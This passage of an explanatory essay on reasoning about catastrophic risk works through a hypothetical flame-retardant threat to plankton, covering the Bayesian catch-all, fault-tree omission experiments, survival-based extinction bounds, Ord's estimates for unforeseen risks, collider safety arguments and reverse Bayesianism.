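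This evidence is fairly weak, as Zhang acknowledges. Unusually high estimates tend to fall when rechecked, even when nobody is biased, because chance errors helped make them high. The reviewer of ALLFED still thought its impact was large, and said the group stood out for its transparency rather than for bad analysis. Some cases also point the other way. An Open Philanthropy employee replied to Zhang that AI-related projects, when examined closely, usually looked almost as likely to do harm as good. Someone whose reasoning simply followed the movement's hopes would have been less likely to reach that conclusion.

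A year later, Zhang concluded that the post had generated "a lot of heat", knew of no useful result from it, and resolved to make more precise criticisms in future. That seems sensible, because people can correct little when told that their whole community is biased, but they can recalculate an estimate when shown that three of its assumptions all err in the same direction.

Motives also affect the quality of the replies. *Motivation gaps*, by a self-described critic of AI risk, concedes that much criticism of effective altruism is hostile or lazy. Someone who believes humanity is in danger may spend years on the argument, while someone who finds the idea silly may spend an afternoon on a rebuttal. So Anna should be careful about counting a poor rebuttal in the essay's favour.

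### Four tests for both sides

Anna can't read anyone's mind, but she can apply the same tests to the toxicologists and to the essay's writer:

1. See what they do when their own money or safety is at stake. If the manufacturer's executives are selling their shares while assuring customers that the retardant is safe, that is a bad sign. The test is less useful for a global catastrophe, because removing treated fabrics from one's own home wouldn't protect anyone from a collapse of the food supply. It also measures sincerity rather than accuracy. If the writer gave up a good salary to publish his warning, he probably believes it, but the mortgage managers believed in the housing market too.
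2. Check whether they examine welcome and unwelcome results equally closely. Kunda describes a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with the methods of whichever study contradicted them. Anna could describe a four-day algae test to both sides without giving the result, and ask whether they would trust it.
3. Find people with the same knowledge and other interests. A chemist at a company that sells a rival flame retardant would be happy to find a problem with this one, so her view that the mechanism fails would be worth more than the manufacturer's. Support for the essay would be more impressive from a marine scientist who gains nothing from the alarm than from someone who raises money to fight it.
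4. Ask what would change their minds before the evidence arrives. The toxicologist might name a concentration in seawater that would worry her, and the writer might name one low enough for him to withdraw the essay. If either can't think of any result that would matter, Anna should give that person's confidence little weight.

Timing matters in the last test. Kunda reports that people reasoned with less bias if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to others, but not if they learned it afterwards. So when Anna writes to a specialist, she should say at the start that she will ask for reasons. She should also write down what would change her own mind, because she has spent weeks on the retardant and may not want to conclude that there was nothing to discover.

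## Estimating the risk from possibilities nobody has listed

Anna knows about the retardant only because one man wrote an essay about it. Without the essay, no list of possible catastrophes would connect flame retardants to plankton, but the danger would be the same. Presumably there are other dangers that nobody has written about. Anyone estimating the total risk to humanity has to leave some probability for them, without being able to search for papers or ask a specialist.

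### The catch-all

Suppose Anna is estimating the chance that something will destroy most of the world's food supply this century. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the first such catastrophe will be a nuclear war, a 0.5% chance that it will be a volcanic eruption, and a 0.5% chance that it will be a crop disease. She has to divide the other 98% between "no such catastrophe" and "something not on my list", which philosophers call the catch-all. The total risk is 2.1% if she gives the catch-all 0.1%, and 12% if she gives it 10%. Both answers obey the rules of probability, which require only that the figures add up to 100%.

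*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* explains that the philosopher Abner Shimony thought scientists should reason about a limited set of "seriously proposed hypotheses" and add to it as people propose more. In 1970 he introduced the catch-all, which is the claim that none of the hypotheses currently in the set is true.

Statisticians had already argued about whether such a claim needs a number. In an exchange published in 1962 and reproduced on the blog Error Statistics in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), George Barnard pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility. Dennis Lindley called this a red herring. In the part reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), he said that his probabilities hold on the assumption that there is nothing new, and that if somebody has a brilliant idea tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Another statistician, Bartlett, objected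 that the new idea's probability would then be zero one day and above zero the next. Lindley replied that it was never zero but "may be ε", a small amount he didn't need to specify.

That is enough to compare the hypotheses on a list. However much probability Anna gives the catch-all, nuclear war remains twice as likely as crop disease. But she wants to estimate the total risk, and she needs a value for ε to do that.

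She might hope to start with a guess and let evidence correct it. To do that, Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence $E$ if the catch-all $C$ is true:

$$P(E\mid C)=\sum_i P(h_i\mid C)\,P(E\mid h_i)$$

Here the $h_i$ are the hypotheses inside the catch-all. Nobody can fill in the right-hand side, because nobody has thought of these hypotheses. Suppose satellites show a slight decline in plankton. Anna should expect that decline if the unlisted danger is a compound that starves plankton of iron, but the decline is irrelevant if the danger is a fungus that attacks stored grain.

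The philosopher John Earman raised another difficulty, which is that the probability of any newly proposed hypothesis has to come out of the catch-all. Suppose the catch-all starts at 1% and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains. The first gets 0.5% and the fifth gets about 0.03%, so a danger proposed fifth would start out sixteen times less probable than if it had been proposed first. It seems sensible for Anna to raise the catch-all's probability after each surprise, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine by how much.

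Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, give the catch-all a set of probabilities instead of a single probability. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, they split the old catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all, and keep the ratios among the older hypotheses unchanged. Anna would then report a total risk between 2.1% and 12%. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but she still has to choose the ends of the range.

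### Whether a failed search means that little is missing

To choose them, she needs some idea of how often people miss things. Philosophers of science have argued about this question for scientific theories. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, a method that *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* calls eliminative inference. This method fails if there are plausible rivals nobody has thought of.

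Kyle Stanford argues that there are usually good theories nobody has thought of yet. According to an older argument, the pessimistic induction, today's successful theories are probably false because many past ones were. Stanford's argument is instead about scientists, who repeatedly failed to think of theories that their own evidence supported just as well and that their successors later accepted. In 1800, for example, most of the evidence for Newton's mechanics would have supported Einstein's about equally well, but nobody had thought of Einstein's. Stanford sees no reason to think that today's scientists are better at coming up with the alternatives. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford's argument against the charge that it is a distraction, and thinks it helps explain why science has sometimes fallen short.

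Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, reason in the opposite direction. If scientists have searched hard for alternatives to a theory and found none, there are probably few to find, which makes the theory more likely to be right. For instance, particle physicists believed that only some version of the Higgs mechanism could account for the data, so from the 1980s they were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find one, and in 2012 it found a Higgs particle.

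Dawid and colleagues prove that a failed search raises the probability that a theory's predictions are correct, provided that:

- the search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives that exist;
- the difficulty of the problem is independent of that number;
- more alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely;
- more alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right;
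- the scientists are unsure how many alternatives there are, and the number makes some difference both to the search and to the theory.

The proof doesn't show how large the increase is. A failed search also makes it more likely that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may be larger.

The same reasoning applies to a list of dangers. Suppose Anna thinks the list is equally likely to be complete or to omit ten serious dangers, and that such dangers are equally likely to be easy or hard to spot. If ten are missing, a search would find none of them 10% of the time if they are easy to spot and 90% of the time if they are hard. When a search finds nothing, her confidence that the list is complete should rise from 50% to 67%. But her confidence that such dangers are hard to spot should also rise, from 50% to 63%. If she had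 already known that they were hard to spot, the failed search would have raised her confidence in the list only to 53%.

Critics have questioned the argument's assumptions. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, generalizes the theorem to deal with the assumption that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent. Tushar Menon objected that the argument has much force only if scientists choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can convince only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without new observations of its subject. This objection matters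 less for Anna, who already treats what experts write as evidence about plankton.

As the reply to Menon suggests, the choice between the two arguments depends on the field's record. Dawid and colleagues suggest that if similar theories in a research programme have kept passing tests, they probably had few alternatives, and scientists can use that experience to judge the next theory. Lists of catastrophes have no such record. A list from 1900 would have omitted nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, and few people have searched systematically for omissions. Stanford's argument therefore seems stronger for human-made dangers. It works less well where people can check every possibility, as when an engineer tests each component of a pump.

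But Stanford's argument gives Anna reason to expect omissions without showing that they are dangerous. Most of what scientists in 1800 had failed to imagine posed no threat to anyone's life.

### How people judge what a list leaves out

In practice, people choose a figure for "something else" by intuition, and psychologists have tested how well they do it. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment that used a fault tree, a chart that divides the ways something can go wrong into branches. Their chart listed reasons a car might fail to start.

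*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which college students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays came from each branch of a chart of causes. One group saw a full chart with six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism. Two other groups saw charts with three of those branches missing. Every chart also had a branch called "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

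Students given a shortened chart moved only a small part of the missing branches' share into "all other problems". They should have moved all of it if they had noticed what was missing. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the chart | Branches missing | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
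|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which is slightly harsh. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. Expertise may have helped, though with so few mechanics it is hard to be sure. Even so, the mechanics gave "all other problems" less than half the share it should have had.

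In a second study, people who saw a shortened chart also thought the car less likely to fail at all, which is more worrying for anyone estimating a total. The reverse error is also possible. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the original article) reports that people thought a branch more important when the chart split it in two. Dividing "pandemics" into six kinds may therefore frighten readers more than leaving it as one.

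The participants may have been partly reasonable. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low figures. The availability explanation is that people don't think of causes the chart doesn't show. The ambiguity explanation is that they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, so they might put a corroded starter cable under "battery". The credibility explanation is that they trust whoever drew the chart to have included the main causes. That trust was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers had removed branches on purpose, but it is often sensible when an engineer drew the chart.

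It is less sensible with a list of catastrophes, because the people who compiled it had no way to know what they were missing. Engineers have made similar mistakes. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for five emergency cooling systems ran close together, and a single fire disabled all five. An analysis that treated the systems as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing them all.

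The experiment therefore gives Anna a reason to raise her first guess for the catch-all, and to write down her own causes before she reads anyone else's list. It doesn't show how much she should raise the guess. The researchers knew how much "all other problems" should have grown because they had removed the branches themselves, but Anna doesn't know which causes her list is missing.

### Estimating unseen kinds from a record

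When the same sort of event happens often, analysts can estimate its risk from past cases instead of intuition. About 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir first fills, according to Slovic and colleagues. That figure includes failures from causes the engineers never considered, so nobody needs to list the causes to use it.

A record can also show how often to expect a cause that isn't in it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If $N$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once, then

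$$P(\text{the next observation is of a new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a fisheries agency has investigated 50 mass deaths of fish. It blamed low oxygen for 20, toxic algae for 15, sewage for 8 and a pesticide for 3. Each of the other four had a cause the agency had seen only once. The estimated chance that the next case has a new cause is 4/50, or 8%.

We can see why this works by removing one case from the file. Its cause is missing from the other 49 only if the agency saw that cause once, which is true of four of the 50 cases. If the next case comes from the same mixture of causes, its cause should be new about as often.

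Catastrophes violate almost every assumption behind this method. Humanity has gone extinct zero times, so the formula gives 0/0. Anna could count smaller disasters instead, but if she found three and each had a different cause, the formula would give 3/3, meaning the next disaster would be certain to have a new cause. The estimate would also depend on how she sorted the causes. If the agency decided that two of its four unusual causes were the same, its estimate would drop from 8% to 4%. Even with plenty of data, the method estimates only how often new kinds of cause occur, not how much harm they do, and the rarest kind may do the most harm.

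Above all, the mixture of causes has to stay the same. Nobody could have used a record of fish deaths from before 1940 to estimate how often DDT would kill fish, because DDT was not yet in use.

Ecologists have another method, which uses the overlap between two counts. Suppose one team lists 20 catastrophic risks, another lists 15, and 12 risks appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the risks, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The two lists contain 23 between them, so two are missing. But this assumes that the teams worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. If the teams have read the same books, their lists will overlap too much and the method will underestimate how many risks are missing.

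### What humanity's survival rules out

For natural dangers there is a better record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. That covers asteroids, volcanoes and every natural danger that nobody has identified. If the chance of extinction is about $\mu$ each year, the probability of surviving $t$ years is

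$$P(\text{survive } t \text{ years})=e^{-\mu t}$$

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, a one-in-ten chance of survival corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000.

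Over a century, those last two limits come to about 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. If the longer record is a fair guide, the total risk of extinction from natural causes, listed or not, is below the 1 in 1,000 threshold used here for a serious risk. The limits apply only to extinction, and a natural disaster that killed a billion people could be considerably more likely.

One objection is that a long record of survival may show only that we were lucky, since nobody would be here to count the years if our ancestors had died out.

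Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if we had survived a high extinction rate by luck, our history would probably be much shorter. Suppose species like ours typically lasted 1,000 years, and developing science took a million years on average but could happen early by chance. Almost all of them would die out before developing science, and the few that succeeded would mostly do so after about 1,000 years. Our history is 200 times as long, so it is still evidence against a high extinction rate. In the simplest version of their model, in which science develops through a single chance event, correcting for this bias never raises the limits by more than a factor of two.

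The reply fails if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, because every species that develops it will then have a 200,000-year record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed schedule is implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

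They also check the limits against evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Both fit a low natural risk.

This method doesn't cover new technology, because it works only for dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. People have survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons, which by the one-in-ten standard rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35. Hardly anyone believed the risk was that high. If the retardant came into use 30 years ago, the limit is 1 in 13 a year. Even that limit makes the retardant look safer than the evidence supports, because the formula assumes the same risk every year, whereas the essay predicts no visible harm until the compound passes a threshold.

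Some dangers are only partly natural. A new disease, for example, can now spread by air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural diseases to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have made them between 14 and 870 times as dangerous, depending on which limit one uses.

### Toby Ord's figure for unforeseen human-made risks

With no record to rely on, any figure for unlisted human-made dangers is a judgement. The best-known comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the survival study. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unforeseen" human-made risks at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, about a fifth of his total risk estimate of 1 in 6.

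*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a review of his figures, points out that the 1 in 30 he gave to unforeseen risks is about 33 times the risk he gave to either nuclear war or climate change. Ord counted named risks such as nanotechnology and microbes brought back from other planets separately, giving 1 in 50 to these "other" human-made risks. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the unforeseen risks anywhere between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10. The reviewer finds even that range surprisingly precise, and suspects that such estimates may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

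The main argument for a high estimate is that the most dangerous risks seem to be ones people recognized only recently, and technology keeps creating more, so there may be worse ones that nobody has discovered. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* makes this argument, though its author is no more than 50% confident that it is correct. One problem is that people have had less time to show that a recently recognized danger is small. In 1942, igniting the atmosphere looked like the worst danger in the world, until physicists calculated that it couldn't happen.

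Another way to test the figure is to ask how much risk someone in 1920 should have assigned to unforeseen dangers. Nuclear weapons are the obvious danger they would have missed, although H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. President Kennedy thought the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would cause extinction, an assumption that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use as an illustration, the crisis carried an extinction risk of between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000. It would take between 67 and 100 such crises to add up to 1 in 30. Ord's figure also includes collapses from which civilization never recovers, which nuclear war might be more likely to cause than extinction, but the gap is still large.

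The comparison changes if it includes AI and engineered pandemics, which nobody in 1920 would have listed either. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the coming century. If that's about right, experience suggests that unforeseen risks can eventually outweigh all the risks people listed, and his estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks doesn't look high. But if his AI estimate is far too high, the estimate for unforeseen risks loses most of its historical support, so the two are much less independent than they look in a table.

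Another reason to keep the figure low applies to any danger, including those nobody has thought of. *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across every environment where people live, and people would have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. This limits the chance of extinction more than the chance of permanent collapse or tyranny, both of which Ord includes.

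Other estimates are scarce. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a probability of 0.1% over a century, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Ord's later update, *The Precipice Revisited*, concentrates on climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, which are the risks with new evidence to discuss. It is hard to imagine new evidence about unforeseen risks, other than the appearance of an unexpected danger or a horizon scan (an organized search for emerging dangers) that kept finding nothing.

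Someone who needs a figure for planning could reasonably try both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 30 and see whether the decision changes. Neither figure is a starting probability for the retardant, because both cover the total risk from all unforeseen dangers, and an essay has already identified the retardant as a possible danger.

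## Setting a starting probability for one unexamined risk

Anna needs a probability for the retardant alone, and the crudest way to get one is to divide up a total. Suppose the human-made dangers that nobody has listed add up to a 1 in 30 chance of catastrophe this century. If there are 100 equally plausible candidates, each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing one.

The average of 1 in 3,000 is the chance of a catastrophe, not Anna's confidence that the risk is serious. It does limit that confidence, because with that average, no more than a third of the candidates can have a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. The share could be much smaller. If one candidate in 20 were serious, with an average chance of 1 in 150, and the rest carried almost no risk, the overall average would still be 1 in 3,000. Anna would then start out 5% confident that the retardant is a serious risk.

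The obvious weakness is that nobody knows how many candidates there are. If there are 1,000 instead of 100, each gets a probability of 1 in 30,000. The result also depends on how Anna groups them. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew imagines someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives a third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. If this person then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, they might reasonably give a quarter to each of the four positions, which raises their probability that Jan is a liberal from a third to a half. Similarly, chemicals that harm plankton get a larger share of the total if Anna counts ten of them separately rather than as one danger.

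### Reasons to depart from equal shares

Equal shares make sense only if Anna can't tell the candidates apart. A feature of the retardant justifies a larger share if it is more common among serious dangers than among harmless ones. Suppose 60% of serious dangers and 20% of harmless candidates have a mechanism that laboratory work supports at every step. Finding such a mechanism would triple the odds and raise Anna's confidence from 5% to about 14%. She can't raise it that far for the retardant, because nobody has tested whether the compound stops plankton from taking up iron.

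A precedent helps in the same way, but only for the part of the story it matches. Industrial chemicals have built up in the sea before, which makes the first half of the essay more plausible, but none has caused a worldwide die-off of plankton.

The probability also depends on the number of steps. The retardant has to reach the sea, turn into the compound, block iron uptake, last long enough to build up, pass the threshold this century, and kill enough plankton to reduce the food supply. If each of these six steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole story has a 1 in 64 chance. At 30% each, the chance is about 1 in 1,400. Small changes in the guesses make a big difference to the answer, and Anna can also lower it as far as she likes by splitting steps, such as dividing "reaches the sea" into sewers, treatment plants and rivers. She should add a step only where the story could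 fail.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose the manufacturer publishes a calculation that puts the risk at one in a billion. Anna shouldn't simply adopt that figure, even if she can't find a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that it is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Write $X$ for "the catastrophe occurs" and $A$ for "the argument is sound". Then

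$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the last term is one in a million. The first term adds just under one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The correction barely changes a moderate estimate such as 10%, but it can lower an alarming one. Suppose the essay's figures imply a 1 in 100 chance of collapse this century. If Anna thinks the essay is 10% likely to be sound, and that the chance of collapse is 1 in 100,000 if it isn't, her overall estimate is about 1 in 1,000.

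Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

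An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

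These error rates probably exaggerate how often a safety argument fails in a way that matters. Most of the errors in the two journals were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom change a conclusion about whether something is safe. But one-in-a-billion figures require extraordinary reliability, and nothing in this record suggests that people achieve it. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that people should take such figures at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

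The hardest quantity to estimate is $P(X\mid\neg A)$. If the manufacturer's calculation is flawed, Anna would return to roughly what she believed before she read it, because the flaw itself wouldn't make the retardant dangerous. She therefore needs a starting probability from outside the formula.

### The collider safety debate

Particle colliders are the main test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract atomic nuclei and turn them into strange matter, until it had converted the whole Earth.

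The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that calculation. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the calculated risk. The safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that humanity's survival is. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

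This is good evidence that experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument. However, the corrected limit was lower than the original, so the case is not evidence that such flaws usually conceal a danger.

Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the safety case for CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider would have to be. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a disaster that would kill 6.5 billion, the last term of the formula has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it bold to assume a chance that low without further argument.

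Physicists arguably had such an argument against the danger that worried people most, black holes. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had three layers. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. The layers share some physics, so the combination is less reliable than that, but Ord and colleagues agree that it is much stronger than any one layer.

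Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticizes what physicists concluded from their own figures. The CERN group put the chance that the Brookhaven collider would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years at no more than 2 in 100 million. With six billion people alive, that limit allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The group also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but over that period its limit is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth. Another group of physicists wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the remark after Kent objected.

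Kent stresses that these figures are upper limits and that the true risk may be zero. The second group also had what it considered compelling theoretical reasons why the disaster couldn't happen, which Kent set aside. His criticism shows that the limits were not reassuring enough by themselves, but gives no reason to think the collider was dangerous.

Kent also lists five conditions for the disaster: strange matter is stable, it can have a negative charge, the collider can produce it in that form, it survives while slowing down, and it then consumes the Earth. Physicists had convincing arguments against the first three, but Kent notes that if those three conditions held, the last two would be plausible. Having five conditions therefore doesn't justify lowering the probability sharply five times, and Anna should ask how likely each step of the essay is if the earlier ones are true.

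### Whether dismissing a catastrophe takes more evidence than raising one

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares this with a criminal trial, where the prosecution has the heavier burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is such a bad mistake. With a possible catastrophe, the worst mistake is to dismiss a real danger, so those who dismiss the risk bear the heavier burden.

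One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were much closer.

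Price's principle concerns how low a probability has to be before we can ignore it. It doesn't make any catastrophe more likely, so Anna can accept it without changing her estimate.

Critics reply that this standard would admit any invented disaster. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone can demand attention by describing a large enough harm, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging." Price concedes that this is a reasonable point but answers that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. His answer about expertise helps Anna less, because no expert has endorsed the essay.

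Ord and colleagues consider the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can describe a plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. That reasoning seems right for a story with no mechanism, but the essay does give a mechanism.

Any probability given to invented disasters also has to be divided among them. If a million equally arbitrary stories shared the entire 1 in 30, each would get only 1 in 30 million, and together they surely deserve much less than 1 in 30. Whether such small probabilities can be ignored depends on the stakes. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people comes to 0.008 expected deaths, which is easy to ignore. But Kent roughly estimates that destroying the Earth would also prevent $10^{17}$ future lives. If those count equally, the same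 chance amounts to an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and almost any story seems to deserve attention.

So the objection is fairly weak if only people alive today count, and much stronger if all possible future people do. On either view, Price's principle is most useful for a risk with specific steps that someone can check.

### When someone thinks of a new possibility

Anna had never considered that a flame retardant could starve plankton until she read the essay. Bayes' rule doesn't cover new ideas like this, because it revises the probabilities of claims that a person has already considered. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for making room for a new possibility. The person reduces the probability of each old possibility by the same proportion, which keeps the ratios between them the same, as Wenmackers and Romeijn's treatment of the catch-all also does.

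Suppose plankton are declining in a bay, and a biologist thinks the cause is 60% likely to be warming, 30% sewage and 10% disease. She then hears about the retardant and gives it 20%. Under the rule, the others fall to 48%, 24% and 8%. Warming remains twice as likely as sewage, which is sensible because the new idea gives her no reason to change that ratio.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The biologist could give the retardant 1% or 50% and still keep the ratios, so reverse Bayesianism can't provide Anna's starting probability.

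It can also give the wrong answer about the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late. Suppose he thinks it 60% likely that they are having an affair, 30% that they are warm friends and 10% that they barely know each other. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning his surprise party. This would explain the lie, and warm friends are the most likely to plan one. He might now give 30% to an affair, 65% to warm friendship and 5% to their barely knowing each other. An affair was twice as likely as warm friendship and is now less than half as likely, though he has learned no new facts about that evening.

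A defender could say that he first made room for the new idea, keeping the ratios, and then changed his mind about the affair in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing caused a separate step. This seems right, because the thought of the party was his reason for changing his mind.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two cases that look the same formally but need different treatment. In one, a guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant he knows of. When he realizes there may be another tenant, he should still think the landlord and Bob equally likely, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises above a half. In the other case, someone is about to toss a coin and thinks the tails side always shows a lion. When she learns that some coins have Stonehenge on that side instead,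 the chance of tails should stay at a half, and the chance of a lion should fall.

Anna faces the same choice when she adds the retardant to the possible causes of a plankton die-off. If she got her original estimate by adding up the causes she knew, she should raise it. If she got it from a record of how often die-offs happen for any reason, the retardant takes its share from the other causes and the total stays the same. But a record from before the retardant came into use can't include its effects, so in that case she should probably raise her estimate too.

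Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save the rule by having people decide which old claims correspond to which new ones before they preserve any ratios. His version can handle Mahtani's cases, though it leaves people some freedom in how they match claims. Anna would still have to use what she knows about plankton to decide which total to hold fixed.

### Why an impressive risk is probably overestimated

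Anna didn't choose the retardant at random. The most alarmed chemists are the most likely to write essays, and she chose this essay because it impressed her more than others she had read.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show what happens when people make several estimates and pick the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the one they pick will probably be too high, because a lucky error helped it come first. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures. When the options are really equal, the highest of three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, and the highest of ten is 1.54 too high. (The standard deviation measures how widely the errors spread.)

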